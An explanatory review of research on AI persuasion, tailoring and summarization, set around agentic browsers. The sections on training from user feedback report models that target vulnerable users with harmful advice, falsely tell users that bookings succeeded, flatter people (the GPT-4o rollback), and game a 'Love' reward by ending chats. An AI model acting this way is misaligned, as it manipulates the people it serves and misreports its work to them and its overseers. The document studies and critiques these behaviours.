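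The learning rule in the email trial used very little of this. Its starting guesses counted about as much as one and a half emails, and they came from the pretest instead of other customers' uploads. Its weak results are therefore not good evidence of what a provider could do with millions of users and years of data.

### Other trials

Two papers on online shops report clearer gains. *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting* (Kaptein, 2011) found that a shop system that built persuasion profiles brought in more revenue than a version that didn't adapt. *Automated adaptive selling* (Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen, 2018) reports three field studies in which people clicked significantly more often when the shop adapted its sales tactics to each customer. Both abstracts give the direction of the effect but not its size. In a large trial, a statistically significant gain can still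 be too small to interest the shop's owner.

A provider could also ask people what persuades them. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) distinguishes explicit profiles, which come from questionnaires, from implicit ones, which come from behavior. *Adaptive persuasive systems* (Kaptein, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2012) tested an explicit profile on 73 people who were trying to snack less. Each person filled in a questionnaire about the kinds of influence that worked on them, then received daily text messages. Those whose messages matched their answers reduced their snacking more than those who got random or deliberately mismatched messages.

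*Persuasive Messages* (Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch, 2014) reanalyzed data from the same trial with stricter inclusion rules, which left 55 people. Matched messages still beat mismatched ones, but they no longer clearly beat random ones. With only about 20 people in each group, the reanalysis could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, neither the email trial nor this reanalysis could show that a profile beat random variety.

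The two analyses of the snacking trial suggest that a profile may be more useful for avoiding a bad tactic than for finding the best one. This would fit Kaptein and Eckles's finding that a generally effective tactic can put some people off. If so, even a crude profile containing little more than a note to avoid countdown timers with this user could be useful to a browser provider.

Most of the field evidence comes from one group of researchers, and Kaptein also had a commercial interest in the idea as Chief Science Officer of Science Rockstars, a company that sold persuasion profiling to websites. This is a reason to want independent trials with published effect sizes, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

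### From watching to experimenting

A browser that only watches people would have trouble building a good profile, however much data it collected. Suppose the mattress shopper buys 30% of the products whose owners' comments she reads, and only 10% of those whose laboratory figures she reads. The comments might still have no effect on what she buys, because she may look up laboratory figures early on, when she is still learning about a product, and read owners' comments only when she has almost decided.

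An assistant that also writes the summaries can separate these explanations. For each product, it could choose at random whether to open its summary with owners' comments or laboratory figures. Because of the random choice, she would be about equally ready to buy before reading either kind. If she still bought more often after summaries that opened with comments, the assistant would have measured an effect of the opening. By the rule of thumb, it would need about 64 summaries of each kind to detect a difference between purchase rates of 10% and 30%.

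Websites have run such experiments for decades, usually by showing different versions of a page to different visitors. An agentic browser could repeat the experiment on one person across every site she lets it read, including sites whose owners have no part in it. She would see only ordinary summaries. The provider might not have to design an experiment, because a system that uses randomized probability matching already makes random choices. The provider would only have to record the probability of each choice, which changes as the system learns, and account for these probabilities in the analysis.

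The assistant could also learn within a single conversation. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach in real time to what the user says, and that over a long interaction it can influence the user in steps too small to notice. When the mattress shopper ignored the laboratory measurement and asked what owners thought, she told the assistant which evidence she wanted, something the shops in the e-commerce trials could not learn from a click.

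The results of these experiments would be hard to interpret. A language model that rewrites a summary to start with owners' comments may also make it longer or more enthusiastic, making it impossible to tell which change mattered. In the email trial, researchers wrote the messages by hand and had people sort them by tactic to check that each matched the intended one. A provider could have a second model sort thousands of summaries this way, though it would need to check that model's labels too. Effects can also carry over between recommendations, since a good experience with one may make the user trust the next, whatever it says.

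A persuasion profile can be used without manipulation. If someone trusts measurements, showing her the measurements first may help her. But the learning rule counts only successes, so if a false countdown gets more purchases from her than a good reason does, the system will use the countdown more, unless someone has excluded false countdowns from the list of tactics.

### Learning without a profile

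A provider's system might also learn to adapt its tactics to people without anyone having listed the tactics. AI companies commonly train language models by scoring their answers and making the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from users, the training favors whatever gets users to approve, which may be better answers or flattery.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. Over several rounds, the researchers retrained it on those ratings. They used four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

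In the therapy setting, the researchers had most users give sensible ratings, but had a minority reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use. Each conversation began with a description of the user, which the model could use to infer whether they were in the minority. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the trained model encouraged their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In some versions, the researchers stated in the description that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such statements.

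The booking setting is closer to what an agentic browser does. A simulated user asked for a booking, the booking tool returned an error, and the user couldn't see what had happened. These users disliked hearing about errors, and after training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. The user of an agentic browser may not watch every step either, so she too might approve of work that the assistant never finished.

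The researchers then tried to prevent these behaviors. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but instead discouraged users from booking, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. These examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests also did not distinguish the original model from the one that targeted 2% of users. A test that averages over typical conversations will usually miss behavior that appears only with a few people.

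These results show that the training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real people. The researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, and real vulnerable users may not give a thumbs-up to the same answers. The model was also given a description of each user, while a browser assistant would have to infer who was vulnerable from users' chats, pages and memories. The models were small by current standards, although the researchers found similar behavior in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also expected better training methods to make such manipulation more effective.

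Training changed this model's parameters so that certain clues about a person led to certain kinds of answers, but the model kept no file on any user. A provider could therefore truthfully say that it keeps no record of what persuades each user, even if its assistant treated gullible users differently from everyone else. If the assistant had browser memory, notes about a user's loneliness or debts could serve as the clues.

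### Feedback from real users

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

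OpenAI's changes to training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings had probably made the flattery worse. ChatGPT's memory of a user also contributed to flattery in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

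OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. In an experiment with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and added tests for flattery to its release process. The experiment was a poor check because it measured users' approval, which the new reward also encouraged.

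The GPT-4o case shows that training on user ratings can contribute to a change that the developer doesn't want and doesn't notice before release. It doesn't show that the model learned which users were easiest to flatter, as the simulated model did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a vulnerable group of 2% would be 10 million people.

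*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment in a live product. The researchers trained a model to predict which answers would get a "Love" reaction and used its predictions as a reward for the chatbot. They tested three versions on randomly chosen users, with no weight, moderate weight and heavy weight on this reward. The more weight the reward had, the more "Love" reactions the chatbot received.

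The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. The version with the heaviest weight also began ending conversations for no good reason, perhaps because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The researchers considered this reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. The experiment confirms with real users that training on reactions can change how a chatbot treats people and have unintended side effects. But the changes were in general style, and the experiment offers no evidence that the chatbot targeted particular users.

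Agentic browsers could provide stronger feedback than heart and thumb ratings. Most people rarely rate an answer, but everyone who uses an assistant for shopping either approves an order or doesn't. If a provider rewarded its assistant for approved orders, the same process could favor whatever gets each kind of person to approve.

### Do providers keep persuasion profiles?

Some companies have openly sold persuasion profiling to online shops. Science Rockstars' PersuasionAPI recorded which persuasion principles and content each visitor responded to, according to SiteTuners' *Persuasion Profiling in 5 Questions*. Zoovu's *Persuasion Profiling* promotes the same idea to shops as a way to personalize how they pitch products as well as which ones they pitch.

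It isn't publicly known whether any provider of an agentic browser keeps profiles of what persuades each user. Google's and Microsoft's product descriptions don't mention any, but they don't necessarily list everything the companies store. A provider also wouldn't need to store a finished profile if it logged which version of a suggestion each user saw and what she did next, because it could calculate one from those logs at any time.

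## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

A user model or persuasion profile helps a seller persuade someone only if a message tailored to that person works better than a good message written for everyone. Language models have made tailoring easy, and researchers have run many experiments on it since 2024, with results ranging from no effect to large effects. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments compare. When researchers give an AI model personal data about some people and withhold it for others, the data usually adds little to the model's persuasiveness.

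### What the 81% figure compares

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a large effect. In the study, 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then randomly assigned them a topic, a side to argue and an opponent, which was either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's answers, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

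The table shows the change in participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent's side after the debate, relative to debating a human who had no personal data about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

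The 81.2% therefore combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no data to some data. It is also a rise in odds, which is larger than the rise in the share of people persuaded. If 20% of people reached a certain level of agreement after debating a human, the odds would be 1 to 4, and raising them by 81.2% would bring the share to about 31%.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The article originally reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues put the rise in odds at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The data may well have helped, but the experiment was too small to establish that it did.

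Later papers often cite these numbers loosely. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* reports the 81.2% without its comparison group, so a reader could mistake it for the effect of personal information alone. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, write that GPT-4 with personal data beat a human in roughly two-thirds of trials. The underlying figure, 64.4%, excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive, which are probably common on a five-point scale.

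Comparisons between AI and human persuaders can't settle whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a fiftieth of a standard deviation). Only one of the seven, the GPT-4 debates, used personal data, so the meta-analysis can help show whether AI is persuasive but provides almost no evidence about tailoring. Meguellati and colleagues ran an experiment with ads matched to people's personalities. Participants chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time and human experts' ads 48.9% of the time, but the experiment had no untailored ad for comparison.

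### The same AI with and without personal data

The largest direct test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them toward a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

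The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

- They added the participant's starting opinion, and the reasons the participant had given for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the participant's opinion and reasons, and nine further items such as age, party and trust in AI.
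- They used a second model, called a reward model, to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, based on the same information.

Averaged over all three methods, personalization moved opinions by an additional 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect was similar for each method and never exceeded one point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization made conversations about 5% more persuasive.

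Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model picks replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model picks replies, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a single message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |

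The last row shows the effect of post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, but the difference between them was about eight times the effect of personalization.

The most persuasive models also gave the most information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between the experimental conditions. But more claims often meant more false ones. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. If these results carry over to shopping, a provider would sell more mattresses by having its assistant make many factual claims about them than by telling the assistant the shopper's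 age and politics.

Every model in this comparison could respond to what the person said, whether or not it had personal data, so the 0.43 points measure only what the data added to a conversation that was already somewhat personal. Likewise, when the mattress shopper mentions her sore back, any assistant can use that, so her browsing history would help only if it supplied something useful that she hadn't said.

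This may also help explain why the estimate from the GPT-4 debates was larger. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. They found no meaningful difference in writing style between debates with and without personal data, and suspect that the data helped GPT-4 choose which issues to raise. That choice matters more when there is room for only a few arguments. In a nine-minute conversation, a model can try several and see which one gets a response.

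### Single messages

Personal data should matter more in a single message than in a conversation, because the model can't learn from the person's replies. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested microtargeting, which means tailoring political messages to individuals or small groups, with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each participant an argument of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some arguments were generic, while others drew on up to nine facts about the participant, such as age, religion, occupation and party. As a check, a third group got messages tailored to false facts about them.

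Compared with no message, generic arguments moved opinions by 6.20 points on average, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The generic messages were clearly more persuasive than the wrongly tailored ones, but the correctly tailored messages didn't differ significantly from either group. Messages based on nine facts about the person were not significantly more persuasive than messages based on one.

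Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype. A message aimed at a typical young Democrat can put off one who isn't typical. Critics warned against concluding from the null result that AI can't improve tailoring. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed, and said their result might be a lower bound because they had tried only one model and one way of instructing it.

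*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two similar experiments, one on immigration and one on schools, each with about 1,800 Americans. GPT-4's messages changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones. This doesn't contradict the 0.43-point gain from tailoring in the British experiments, because the American experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more and would probably have missed a gain that small.

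### Data, topics and outcomes

The experiments also use different kinds of personal data. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that findings conflict partly because researchers use personalization in different ways. Many give the model only demographic facts, which are a weak guide to what persuades someone. Personality might be a better guide. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies whose results favor ads matched to personality. But the British experiments used people's own reasons for their opinions, which seem at least as relevant as personality, and still found only a small effect.

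The effect of tailoring also depends on the topic. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, tailored messages about sanctions on China moved opinions by 7.29 points, while generic messages moved them by 11.94. On digital privacy, the tailored messages did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues found that tailored arguments had a statistically significant advantage over human debaters on topics where people had weak or moderate opinions, but not on topics where opinions were strong. The estimate for the strong-opinion topics was still a 64.2% rise in odds, with a very wide confidence interval, so this result is not good evidence that strong opinions resist tailoring.

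Nearly all of this evidence concerns political opinions. In those studies, the researchers choose the position and the model can change only the argument. A shopping assistant could also change which product it recommends, and buyers need less persuasion when the product suits them.

Finally, the studies measure different outcomes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of studies released up to October 2025, reports that the personality-matched ads scored well when people rated how persuasive they were. A person's rating of an ad may not match its effect on their beliefs or behavior.

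In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave Americans a ten-cent bonus, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post, written by either GPT-4.5 or a person. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and others were tailored to a group unlike the reader.

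In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, while wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, readers donated 13.7% of their bonus after reading a tailored post, 11.1% after a generic one and 11.0% after a wrongly tailored one. The gain from tailoring was statistically significant but was only about a quarter of a cent. The same readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

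The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts but had new human writers, who wrote the tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for a prize. The better result may therefore be partly due to the human writers, although the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped.

In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten language models tried to persuade simulated "clients" played by another model. Access to the client's profile raised the models' persuasion scores in debates by 18.24% on average. But the client was acting out that same profile, so the profile was complete and correct by design. The model that played the client also did the scoring. In a check with five real people, scores from conversations with them correlated only moderately with scores from conversations with simulated versions of them. The result shows that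 models can use a perfect profile, but the 18.24% is a poor guide to how much an imperfect one would help them persuade real people.

### Heart rate and pupil size

In most of these experiments, the model received its data before the conversation began. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that received new data as the person reacted. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of them, the chatbot received data on how much these measures had varied since its last message. Until halfway through the session, participants weren't told that the chatbot received this data.

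Participants' opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%), compared with 12 of 46 without it (26%). Some of these conversations took place after participants knew about the sensing, so the totals don't measure the effect of secret sensing alone. The average shift on a seven-point scale was 0.57 points larger with sensing, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.07.

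Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. After they were told, the gap shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. Knowing about the sensing may have made people more critical, but the disclosure always came at the same point, so they may also have become tired or grown used to the chatbot.

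The main weakness is that the sensing came with extra instructions. When the chatbot received the signals, the researchers also told it to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply. The other conversations had neither the signals nor these instructions, so the instructions alone could have made the chatbot more persuasive. Question marks appeared in 68% of its replies when sensing was on and 92% when it was off. It may have persuaded more people simply because it made more statements and asked fewer questions.

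An earlier test by the same team offers some evidence that the signals mattered. Judges thought the replies adapted to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both signals and instructions, but in only 15.1% when it had instructions alone. The test didn't show that the model had identified anyone's emotions correctly or that the adaptation persuaded anyone. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate would have been a better control.

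The study also had only 24 participants, drawn from a university, and each person discussed a different topic in each conversation. With so few people, the statistical method used for the opinion shifts can understate the uncertainty, and the lower end of the confidence interval is already close to zero. The results justify a larger study, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the effect.

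An agentic browser receives a user's follow-up questions and clicks, which show how the user is reacting, though it doesn't normally receive their pulse. If the result holds up, such reactions may be more useful for persuasion than a list of facts about the user.

### Months of browsing

No published experiment appears to have tested how well an assistant that someone relies on can persuade them using months of their browsing. The closest is probably *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people used a chatbot over five days, though that is very different from months of browsing. Some versions of the chatbot drew on earlier conversations or survey answers, and others had no personal data. Several of the changes the study found came mainly from using the chatbot repeatedly, whether or not it was personalized.

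There are good reasons to expect larger effects from an agentic browser. Its data could be far more specific than the data in these experiments. Knowing that the mattress shopper has read three pages about return fees is more useful to a seller than knowing that she is 45 and votes for a certain party. The assistant could also learn from its failures with her, while most of these experiments gave the model only one attempt. Researchers are already designing systems that learn from past attempts. *MERIT* (2026) describes an insurance sales agent that records how past negotiations with a customer went and which concessions worked. Before it replies, it looks up the eight most relevant lessons.

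Relying on an assistant could also affect how persuasive it is. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders that had been consistently helpful were more successful in the final round than those with a mixed record. For human persuaders, the record made little difference. However, the AI's success didn't rise significantly from the first round to the last. People seem to have trusted it from the start and lost that trust when it misled them. An assistant that has given good advice for months may therefore be no more persuasive than a new one, but it would have kept the user's initial trust, which it could then misuse.

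A browser assistant also wouldn't need to persuade anyone to start a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a paid study would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI. The mattress shopper, by contrast, opened the side panel herself for help with a purchase.

Personal details may add little to a message's persuasiveness. Generic messages from a good model are already persuasive, which leaves less for tailoring to add. In the experiments, going from one personal fact to nine made no clear difference, so going from nine to nine hundred might not either. Much of what a browser records would also be irrelevant to any one decision. If the shopper asks the assistant a few questions about mattresses, she may tell it most of what it needs to know anyway.

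Mistakes are another problem. Suppose tailoring gains *G* points over a generic message when the profile is right and loses *L* points when it is wrong. Tailoring every message then pays off only if the share of correct profiles, *p*, is high enough:

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

The British conversations suggest that tailoring adds 0.43 points. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to false facts did 3.08 points worse than generic ones. At those rates, about 88% of profiles would have to be correct for tailoring to break even with generic messages. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines conversations in one country with single messages in another. The true threshold may be lower, because the false messages relied entirely on wrong facts and a real profile would usually be only partly wrong. Still, errors can easily cancel out a small gain. In the General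 User Model studies, participants rated 76% to 79% of the system's statements about them as correct.

If months of browsing raised the gain to 3 points, the threshold would fall to about 51%. A provider could also avoid many of the mistakes by tailoring only on high-confidence predictions about the user and sending the generic message otherwise, though it would then tailor fewer messages.

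## How can an assistant influence a reader by summarizing and selecting?

An assistant can influence someone without writing her any arguments. It can open some pages and skip others, leave a fact out of a summary, rank one product above another, or choose what to buy for her. None of these forms of mediation requires a detailed user model, so the small gains from tailoring messages are weak evidence of how well they work.

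### Reordering a feed

Some of the best evidence comes from X (formerly Twitter). In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the feeds of 1,256 users during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored the political posts for eight kinds of content, such as hostility toward the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The model flagged posts that contained at least four.

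*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added flagged posts to others' feeds. Each group had its own randomly assigned control group with an ordinary feed. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

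On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both effects are small and their intervals come close to zero, though Piccardi and colleagues compare each to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Changing the feed also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but this effect no longer showed up in the survey at the end.

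The experiment changed which posts people saw as well as their order. In one group, the extension added posts from other participants' feeds, which X might never have shown those users. In the other group, the extension moved flagged posts down without deleting any. Participants saw 91% fewer of these posts than their control group did, although they would have reached them by scrolling far enough. Moving an item to the bottom of a long list can have nearly the same effect as removing it.

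Most participants (74.2%) said they hadn't noticed any impact on their experience of X. They could have compared their feed with the one on a phone without the extension, but an ordinary feed changes so often that a difference would have proved little. Like this extension, an agentic browser sits between the website and the reader.

### Which pages the reader opens

A summary can lead a person to read fewer pages even when it links to all its sources. Researchers can measure this using Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear on many of its search pages.

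For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans in early 2026 to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid Google's AI Overviews and moved the other results up. In searches where Google offered an Overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people who couldn't. The effect was concentrated in searches where the Overview was at the top of the page. In a later article with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks.

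People who lost the Overviews reported being just as satisfied with their searches and finding information just as easily. This suggests that people don't much miss a summary when it is removed, or the pages they would otherwise have read when it is shown. The Overviews may still have saved time that people didn't think about when they filled in the survey.

Readers rarely check a summary against its sources. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, participants clicked on one of its cited sources about 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one. The study was observational, so it can't show that the Overviews caused people to stop browsing, but this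 limitation doesn't affect the 1% figure.

A Google page still shows the ordinary results below the summary, but an assistant asked to research mattresses might open six pages out of thousands and show the mattress shopper only those six. If she opens them, she would catch a misquoted price. She wouldn't find out that the assistant skipped a critical review near the top of its search results unless she ran the search herself, which she was trying to avoid by using the assistant.

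People do notice larger changes. Agarwal and Sen sent every search by a third group to Google's AI Mode, a chatbot that replaces the usual results page. Many people in that group dropped out, and many others installed extensions to get around AI Mode. Participants in the experiment generally didn't work out what the researchers were testing.

### Which facts survive

Suppose one of the reviews that the assistant reads contains five facts about a mattress:

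- The reviewer's back pain eased within three weeks.
- The mattress costs $849 and comes with a 100-night trial.
- It got hot on summer nights.
- Its edge sagged after eight months.
- Sending it back costs $99.

The assistant could write, "The reviewer's back pain eased within three weeks. The mattress costs $849 and comes with a 100-night trial." It could also write, "The mattress got hot on summer nights, and its edge sagged after eight months. Returning it costs $99."

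The shopper has a sore back and $900, so she would probably order the mattress after reading the first summary and look elsewhere after reading the second. Every sentence in both summaries is faithful to the review, but the first summary still misleads her, because most people would assume that the trial is free.

To discover the problem, she would have to read the whole review or ask the assistant what it left out. Asking is quick and often worth doing, but the same assistant would also choose which facts to include in that answer. She might learn more by asking, "What in this review would put me off buying?", because that is harder to answer with more praise.

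*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of a text. Four language models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model labeled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the review's in about 15% of cases for three of the models and in 34.5% for the fourth. The most common change was from positive to neutral. The models turned a negative review into a positive summary only about 1% to 2% of the time.

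The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, covers more models and reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary than after reading the original review. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the test had 70 participants. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the reviews, a gap of 32 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive. The result therefore shows that such summaries can change what people say they would buy, but it doesn't measure how ordinary summaries affect actual sales. The models were also small or old by current standards.

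Other summaries err in the seller's favor. *Soft Deception by Design*, a slide deck on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where travelers most need to see the complaints. Such a pattern can affect bookings even if no one intends it.

### Order and wording

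A summary also has more influence when people read it before customer reviews. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to judge four products they might buy for a friend. After seeing the seller's description, half saw an AI summary and then four customer reviews, while the other half saw the reviews first. The researchers took real summaries from Amazon and made opposite versions by reversing each judgment, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use".

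Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a summary moved people's attitude toward the product by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the customer reviews, and by about 0.39 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. Negative summaries had larger effects than positive ones, perhaps partly because the seller's description had already given people a good impression that left little room for improvement.

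Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The reviews could undo a misleading first impression. But participants had to look at the reviews to finish the study, while the data from Google searches suggest that most people who see a summary stop there.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect on debated health issues. In the study, 2,004 people saw mock search pages with an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary shifted attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while those about benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing the summary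 at the top of the page rather than in the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support.

A summary about harms contains different facts from one about benefits, so this experiment can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of selection. Wording can matter by itself. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same options are described in different terms. For example, an assistant could tell the mattress shopper that nine in ten owners kept the mattress or that one in ten returned it.

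Wording is probably the easiest form of mediation to check, because the shopper can ask for the original sentence and compare the two. She can also see the order of the items, but since something has to come first, she can't tell from one answer whether the top item belongs there. She could ask for the same list sorted by price or by return fee and see whether her favorite changes.

### When a suggestion appears

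Agentic browsers can also help people write emails, comments and reviews. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a writing assistant can change its user's mind. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favor one side. A suggestion appeared shortly after each time the writer paused for three quarters of a second.

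People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to write sentences supporting social media as those who wrote alone, and an assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, because people who wrote quickly were more affected. But only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant, and in a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

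Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. A writer can read and reject each suggestion, but no single one looks suspicious, so to see the bias she would have to collect twenty of them and count how many took each side.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), found the same kind of shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes moved by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and that even people who accepted no suggestions shifted. The assistant also had a stronger effect than a fixed list of similar arguments. This suggests that an argument's timing matters, though suggestions that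 appear during writing also differ from a list in other ways, such as the attention they demand. According to The Transmitter, neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift.

People may be influenced this way even when they use good judgment. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they chose from. The mattress shopper could similarly approve every step of a search and still end up with a mattress she wouldn't have chosen from the full list.

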